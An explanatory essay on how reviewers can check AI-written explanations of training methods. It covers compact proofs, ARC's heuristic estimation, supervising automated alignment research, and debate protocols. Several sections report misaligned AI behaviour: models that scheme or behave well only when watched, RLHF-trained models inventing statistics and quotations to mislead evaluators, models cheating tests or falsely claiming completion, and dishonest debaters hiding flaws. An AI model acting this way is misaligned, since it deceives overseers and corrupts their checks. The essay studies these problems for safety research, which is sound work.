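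An assessor could therefore ask whether all the explanations that pass testing predict the same behavior in use, which is less demanding than asking for a single explanation. But nobody can list all such explanations for a large network, and they may not even take the same form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that early researchers described some networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states, not as circuits.

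Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards. An explanation could be required to account for all of the network's internal states, with a causal reason for leaving out any component, and to pass several kinds of test. They don't think preferring simpler explanations would be enough. It would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

### Proofs that depend on understanding the network

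Interventions and benchmarks cover only the inputs that researchers try, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of those inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as prompts get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than six billion billion four-word prompts.

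In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used an understanding of the mechanism to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name the largest number in a short list. In one version, each list had four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists.

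These networks have an attention mechanism that determines how much each number in the list contributes to the output. They roughly give most weight to the largest number and copy it. A proof that uses this fact can group lists by their largest number, their last number and the strongest competitor to the largest, and work out the worst case for each group instead of considering every list. This leaves about 64³, or 262,000, groups.

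Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, each of which gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Checking every list showed that the networks were more than 99.9% accurate on average. The proof based on groups of lists guaranteed well over 90%. Shorter proofs, which used more of the mechanism to check fewer combinations, guaranteed roughly 80%, and the shortest guaranteed less than half. The networks were the same throughout, so the weaker guarantees reflect the limits of the proofs rather than more errors by the networks.

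The guarantees become weaker because the networks follow the simple algorithm only approximately, and their weights contain many small deviations with no apparent pattern. A short proof can't cover every deviation individually, so it has to allow for the worst possible combination. Suppose there are 64 deviations, each of size 0.1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, but the worst case is 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key challenge for the approach, and the problem would presumably be even harder in networks with many layers.

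They also found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave better bounds. This suggests that an assessor could compare two AI-written explanations by the bounds they support for the same length of proof, without having to trust whoever wrote them. If an explanation is wrong, a proof based on it will give a poor bound or fail, but it won't establish anything false, because a computer checks every step.

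### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants to derive a network's behaviour from its weights without requiring a proof. It would assume that errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, rather than assume that they combine in the worst way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's description of the programme, defines a heuristic as a quantitative approximation that may lack a rigorous justification. A heuristic argument combines such approximations.

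Mathematicians already argue like this. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But a number near *n* has a chance of about 1 ÷ ln *n* of being prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be

1 ÷ (ln *n*)²

Adding this up for all numbers below a million gives a prediction of about 6,200 pairs, and the total grows without limit as the range increases. The actual number is 8,169. The estimate is too low because the two numbers aren't independent. For example, if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which makes *n* + 2 more likely to be prime. Allowing for this and similar facts about other divisors raises the prediction to about 8,250. So a heuristic argument can be wrong, but people can improve it by pointing out structure it left out.

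ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of neural networks mechanistically, which means without ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model does well on 100 random inputs, a tester would normally infer that it does well on average. A mechanistic estimate can't rely on that inference and has to be derived from the weights. This restriction matters for a model that behaves well only when someone is watching.

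An estimate can be mechanistic and still be useless. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that chooses between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one could estimate that it is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore asks how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. It conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling.

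The plan for alignment, according to ARC's researcher, is as follows:

1. Monitor a model's training and detect structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn this structure into advice that improves a mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour.
3. Use the estimate to calculate something that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

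If this worked, developers could find out how often a model would fail before it ever failed. The result would be a kind of mechanism account, but a computer program would use it and people might never read it.

The reason to monitor training, and not just study the finished network, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code in a reasonable time beyond what it outputs for each input. If an algorithm were scrambled this thoroughly in a network's weights, inspecting them could not feasibly reveal how it worked, but someone who had watched the algorithm form might still know what it was.

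### What ARC has achieved so far

The clearest result is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network, with random weights. The goal is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, which is usually done by running a sample of inputs and averaging the outputs.

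Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and, without running the network on any of them, works out an approximate distribution for the activations in each layer in turn, until it reaches the output. It describes each distribution by the activations' averages, how pairs of them vary together, and more complicated relationships among three or more. Tracking more of these relationships takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

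For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a target error of ε, the computation time grows as follows:

- sampling: *n*² ÷ ε²
- the new method: *n* ÷ ε², if ε is small enough

So the advantage over sampling increases with the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

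The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 inputs, and its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 inputs would have only about a 1% chance of containing such an event. Estimates this good would be very useful to a developer who worries about behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

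But the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates become less reliable once training begins. Their next idea is to treat the weights of a trained network as partly structured and partly random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) post about the paper, acknowledges that the methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* had already reported progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but these are far simpler than a language model.

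### Doubts about the programme

ARC's hopes for trained networks depend on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely with random weights, there should be a structural reason that someone can state. Testing this idea requires knowing what a network without special structure looks like. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose certain random networks as candidates for this baseline because the networks' outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

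In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, explains why he finds the principle plausible. Mathematicians and physicists who meet a surprising pattern have nearly always explained it eventually, and he thinks neural networks are very likely no different except in scale. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

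The weakest part currently seems to be finding structure and describing it in a useful form. ARC's researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. He thinks good toy examples would be a major advance and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, still describes them as "uninterpreted" in its subtitle.

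Critics, including a former ARC researcher, also doubt that researchers can separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the names occurred together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. But if researchers may take some regularities as given, they might also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, and then their explanation would be worthless for safety.

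ARC's partial answer is now to allow sampling to learn about the world but not about the model. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nobody has optimised the facts of nature to do so. This distinction seems sensible, but ARC has done little concrete work on applying it to real data.

ARC would like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, meaning that something other than the usual mechanism produced it. This is the part of the programme closest to the question of why a training method works, but it is also one of the least developed. ARC's researcher reports that nobody has yet stated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

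### From a theorem to the trained model

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe the model developers actually trained. Wu and colleagues' theorems, for example, assume random weights and polynomial activation functions. Their method still worked well in experiments with a non-polynomial function, so breaking that assumption did little harm. Every trained network also breaks the assumption of random weights, which matters much more.

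Developers can check some assumptions by measuring them. The theorem about batch normalisation guarantees a smaller gradient if the learned scale is smaller than the standard deviation of the layer's outputs. Anyone with access to the training run can record both numbers and compare them. Assumptions about the inputs a model will receive in use are harder to check. Gross and colleagues' guarantees treat every list of numbers as equally likely. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could still be wrong on about 840,000 of the 16.8 million lists, which might be the ones some user cares about.

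These theorems also concern particular networks, or random ones, whereas an account of a training method has to explain how the training signal produces the internal change. Proving that one trained model ignores users' opinions would not show that the method will make the next model ignore them. Developers could try to prove it again for each new model, but then they would be relying on the proofs and not on an understanding of the method.

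A theorem may also be about the wrong property. Suppose an automated researcher proves that changing the user's stated opinion never changes the model's answer to any question of a certain form. A model that always picks the first option satisfies this theorem. The researcher could also require the answers to be correct, but if the theorem covers only questions in the training format, a model that fits account B still satisfies it. Extending the theorem to ordinary conversation would require a mathematical definition of expressing an opinion, which nobody has.

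The difficulty is greater for broader goals. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores how good a model's actions are, which an ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the programme. The function would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. Some critics argue that analysing a model's computation cannot do this alone, because whether an action is helpful or manipulative depends on what people wanted and their situation. They accept that narrower properties are easier to define, such as whether a system takes an irreversible action without asking for confirmation.

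## Whether people can judge an explanation written by an AI

Experiments, interventions and proofs can settle some links in an explanation of a training method, but people still have to judge the others. Suppose researchers find that the flattery method works as account A claims in a small model: the user's opinion loses its influence in every format they try. If the developer wants to use the method on a much larger model, no measurement on the small one can show how strongly this result should count as evidence about the large one. Steel advises comparing the stages most likely to differ, but someone has to judge which stages those are.

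People also have to decide whether an experiment tested the link it was meant to test, and whether the list of rival accounts is long enough. An AI system that wrote the explanation will probably have offered answers to these questions too, so readers have to assess its reasoning as well as its data.

### Research tasks that are hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call a task "crisp" if people can verify success and experts agree on what counts as correct. Writing the code for an experiment is an example. A "fuzzy" task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what makes something a bus. But a fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

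Deciding what can be learned about a large model from a small one seems to be a task of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the similar example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw) is to whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next one. The plan's final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. They assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong:

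1. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on proxies and judge what these imply.
2. They then have to combine many results whose errors are related.
3. Both tasks are hard to supervise, so people make systematic errors in them that other people miss. AI agents trained on human judgements will do the same.
4. These errors are likely to be harder to find in research by AI agents than in research by people.
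5. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous system first.

They give five reasons for the fourth step:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of. It removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.
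- **Correlation.** Agents that share weights, training data and training processes will tend to make the same errors. Ten agents may therefore provide much less independent confirmation than ten people.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can, which gives reviewers less time for each result and makes it harder to notice how the results depend on one another.
- **Arguments that people can't evaluate.** A solution for very capable systems might rely on concepts that people can't follow.

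Combining results can mislead even if each result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. For illustration, suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the odds of scheming start out even, ten independent papers would reduce the probability to less than 0.002%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the results would look just as good for a scheming agent. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

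This assumption would be easy to spot, but others may not be. The relationships can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed it couldn't may stop holding at once. Developers could simplify their assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an agent picks those papers, the developers have to trust its choice.

The last step is that developers may not be able to rely on trial and error. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Scientists have often been wrong for a long time, sometimes without putting anyone in danger. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the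 idea.

This argument seems to be a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research. They give evidence that current models often cheat or overstate their results on difficult tasks. On impossible programming tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

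Research done by an AI agent is also easier to review in some ways, because developers can do things with an agent that they can't do with a human author. They can keep a complete record of what it did, run it again with different instructions, or ask fresh copies to argue for the opposite conclusion. These methods help most with errors that leave a trace in the record, such as an experiment the agent ran but didn't report.

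### When one system writes both the method and the explanation

The concern about correlation is especially relevant if the same automated researcher designs a method and explains it. Suppose it writes all the flattery questions in one format because it never considers that a model might learn to recognise the format. For the same reason, it is unlikely to mention account B when it explains the result. If it also writes the tests, it may use the same format again. The same oversight would then affect the method, the explanation and the tests, so a reader would learn very little from finding them consistent.

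Training the researcher on reviewers' approval could make this worse. An explanation like account A is simple and reassuring, and it covers every situation the developer cares about. A more accurate explanation might be that training reduced flattery a lot on questions like those used in training, somewhat on other factual questions, and hardly at all when the user seemed upset. If reviewers prefer the simpler explanation, the researcher will learn to write explanations like it, even without intending to mislead.

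The volume of work is already a problem. In Anthropic's August study, agents wrote 1,601 mini-papers. At one hour per paper, a reviewer working 40 hours a week would need 40 weeks to read them. Arguments that people can't follow seem less of a problem so far, since people could still understand all the agents' ideas in the April study.

A developer could ask a different system to write the explanation, or at least to look for competing explanations. This should help if the second system has different weaknesses, but even systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and from similar human judgements.

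### How easily a bad explanation can satisfy people

People can be misled about mechanisms even without an AI. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less, while a bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the brain areas involved, which added nothing to the logic.

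Weisberg and colleagues tested people with no training in neuroscience, students on an introductory course, and experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to the novices and students. It didn't have this effect on the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it.

Later experiments mostly support the basic finding. In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect of irrelevant neuroscience, and adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also liked explanations in other sciences better when these included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, *Neuroscience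 explanations really do satisfy*, covered 60 experiments and found an effect that was modest on average but varied greatly between studies.

An explanation of a training method that names layers, directions and neurons also uses a more fundamental level of description. Nobody in these experiments was judging AI research, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it would be sensible to ask, for each internal detail, whether the conclusion would change if that detail were false. The experts' results are encouraging, though they could use a mature science to recognize which details were irrelevant. Few people understand the inside of a large language model that well.

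### Training a model to win approval

Weisberg's explanations were written to be good or bad, whereas a model trained on human approval may learn what people find convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people would probably approve of. A second model usually predicts this approval because asking people every time would be too expensive.

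In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers used small models with about seven billion parameters. For the question task, they trained one version with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because they had noticed that people tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

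People then evaluated 250 outputs from each model without being told whether the model had been through this training. For questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming tasks, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
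|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

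The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented authoritative-looking statistics and quotations, and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

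The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A flaw that training produces by accident may look different inside the network from one planted on purpose, so developers who calibrate their checks on planted flaws may miss it.

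Later work casts doubt on how much we can learn about ordinary RLHF from these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check whether the answer was right.

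Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the chatbot-preference reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passages. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell during training as it had originally. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, but they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. The original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

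This criticism seems right about the size of the effect in normal training, but the faulty set-up resembles the case of a mechanism account quite closely. When a model can't work out the right answer and whatever assigns its reward can't recognise one, training can only make the answer sound more convincing. An automated researcher that doesn't know why its method works, and learns from reviewers who don't know either, would be in much the same position. When the truth was available to both models, training mostly improved accuracy. So one remedy is to give reviewers better evidence, such as results from experiments that distinguish between rival accounts, before anyone uses their approval as a reward.

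### Two papers that experts rejected

The evaluators in that experiment had only minutes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave experts much longer. They gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked researchers who wrote those papers, and had already spent months on the questions, to review what the agents wrote.

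One question was how language models represent personas and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. They did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments.

The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their main criticisms were about reasoning:

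- In the paper on personas, the agent seemed to have picked the traits it studied by hand, and one of its measures was potentially circular. The reviewer, David Africa, thought the results came from choices the agent made after seeing the data.
- In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".
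- Both papers were hard to read. Africa found his so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found.

Someone who declared account A true after a brief search for a format detector would be making the same mistake. The error is in what they infer from the evidence, so checking the code would not reveal it.

The agents don't seem to have been dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the records, and the agents tended to abandon their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. But they did so after small, weak experiments, and then presented the negative findings as substantial.

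It is reassuring that experts recognized the faults in these papers. However, there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. The papers were also bad enough to be easy cases. Better agents might make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones could be much harder to see.

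The study also shows that a thorough review can take a lot of expertise. Each reviewer had already tried to answer the question, and a careful review took days. When an automated researcher invents and explains a new method, there may be nobody who has already studied why it works.

### Independent critics

AI critics could do some of this reviewing. In the same study, the agents could send drafts to a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the experts later found. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out that something else would work.

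The criticism had little effect. The reviewer listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. When one of the outside tools was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A developer who relies on AI critics should therefore ask them which fault would most undermine the conclusion, and have someone other than the author decide whether the response is adequate.

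Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate these critics are, because both papers deserved rejection and a critic that rejected everything would have done just as well. Measuring accuracy would require testing the critics on a mix of good and bad papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team gets an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how often a given review process misses errors, but only the kinds of errors the first team thought of.

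People can easily check a specific objection. If a critic proposes a rival account, for example, researchers can change the format and see what happens. But if the critic says it can't think of a rival account, researchers can't verify that none exists.

### Debate

A debate gives the critic an incentive to find the strongest objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. Irving et al. hoped that judging a debate would be easier than answering the question.

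*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One agent writes the code, and the other says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first agent traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. They turn out to disagree about which version of the library the program uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

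A debate about the flattery method might go the same way. A critic says that the model still defers to users, and the author replies that it does so only on questions it can't answer correctly on its own. The critic then names a question that the model answered correctly before the user expressed an opinion, so the judge only has to read two transcripts.

This works if the critic can find where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this problem "obfuscated arguments" and had no solution to it.

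For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater says that it is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten statements must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can only guess which. If they pick a range without a factor, the dishonest debater divides it again and successfully defends the statement about it, so the judge sees one statement after another hold up.

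Claims about neural networks can have the same structure. An automated researcher might say that the user's opinion no longer affects the answer through any part of a large network, and support this with a separate claim about each part. If the model still flatters people in some conversations, a critic might have good reason to think that one of these claims is false without knowing which one.

### Letting the critic express doubt

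Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different kind of debate for this situation. One agent, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each claim is and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down the same way until they reach a question a person can answer. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was large.

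Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both agents know that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error is at most about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it can't find.

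Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average without using much more compute than the prover. The second result holds even if the prover's argument is obfuscated, which is a considerable advance on earlier forms of debate.

The first result requires two assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly. The argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

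ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

A mechanism account is much less stable for its size, because every link has to hold. With four links, ρ is 4, the highest possible value for an argument with four parts. If the estimator has a 10% doubt about each link, the doubt about the conclusion can reach 40%. An account with 20 necessary links would have a ρ of 20. The new kind of debate saves the most effort when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims, so it is least useful for long chains like this. Researchers could make an account more stable by supporting each link with several independent kinds of evidence.

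The assumptions also have to hold very reliably. One theorem guarantees that the prover will be right more than 95% of the time once training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. For an argument with a ρ of 4 that the agents break down three times, the proof requires each assumption to fail on no more than one question in 25,600. Debate might work well under weaker conditions, but experiments would have to show that, and most experiments on debate so far have used language models as both judges and debaters.

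The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the procedure can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Some good methods would therefore fail a developer's review, which is usually better than accepting a bad one.

The paper's history also shows how hard it is to check a precise argument. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the authors found and corrected the error.

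Any form of debate depends on a person correctly answering a small question at the end. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible in alignment research. If a debate about the flattery method comes down to whether a small model is similar enough to a large one, the judge faces much the same difficulty as at the start. They also say that existing procedures can't satisfactorily combine uncertain results that may be wrong for the same reason. These doubts come partly from someone who takes the approach seriously, since Irving helped to invent debate and worked on both of these later papers. Breaking a question down can still help if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but nobody yet knows how often they are in alignment research.

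### Judging the researcher as well as the explanation

People can also ask how far to trust whatever produced an explanation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 proposal for automating alignment research helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To learn whether a physics textbook is accurate, for example, someone could check its contents or find out who wrote it and how, and most people do some of both.

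Carlsmith points out that when we read a human colleague's work, we usually have evidence about how it was produced. We may know that they are honestly trying to find the truth, and how careful they have been before. We know less about an AI system's habits, so we have to examine its outputs more closely or study the system itself. We can study it by testing how well it does on problems that people can check and whether this carries over to slightly harder ones, or by inspecting its internal activity. A scheming system could defeat both methods by behaving well on the problems it knows people can check or by interfering with the evidence.

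Developers can calibrate tests by planting a known flaw, and they could calibrate an automated researcher the same way. They might train one model to fit account A and another to fit account B, hide which is which, and ask the researcher to explain both. Over many cases, they could count how often it proposed the true account and how confident it was when it was wrong. The cases would have to be new, because the researcher could remember published explanations. A good record would be evidence that the researcher is reliable, but only on cases simple enough for people to construct.

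Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about research that makes testable predictions. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging work in sciences such as biology, and that much alignment research is similar. He is less optimistic about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or formal proof. People have long argued about philosophy, politics and the distant future and still disagree, so he considers human reflection alone a weak check. He hopes that AI systems can do much of the testable research first, and that people can use the results to improve how they judge the rest.

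The two positions differ less than they seem to. Carlsmith accepts that combining different kinds of evidence into a judgement about safety is partly conceptual, and this step worries Bowkis and colleagues most. They disagree mainly about how much of the work leading up to that judgement people can check by experiment.

When an automated researcher explains a mechanism, it could help reviewers by stating its judgements separately from its findings and giving its reasons for each judgement. Reviewers would then know which parts of the explanation depend on an experiment they can repeat, and which depend only on an argument they found convincing.
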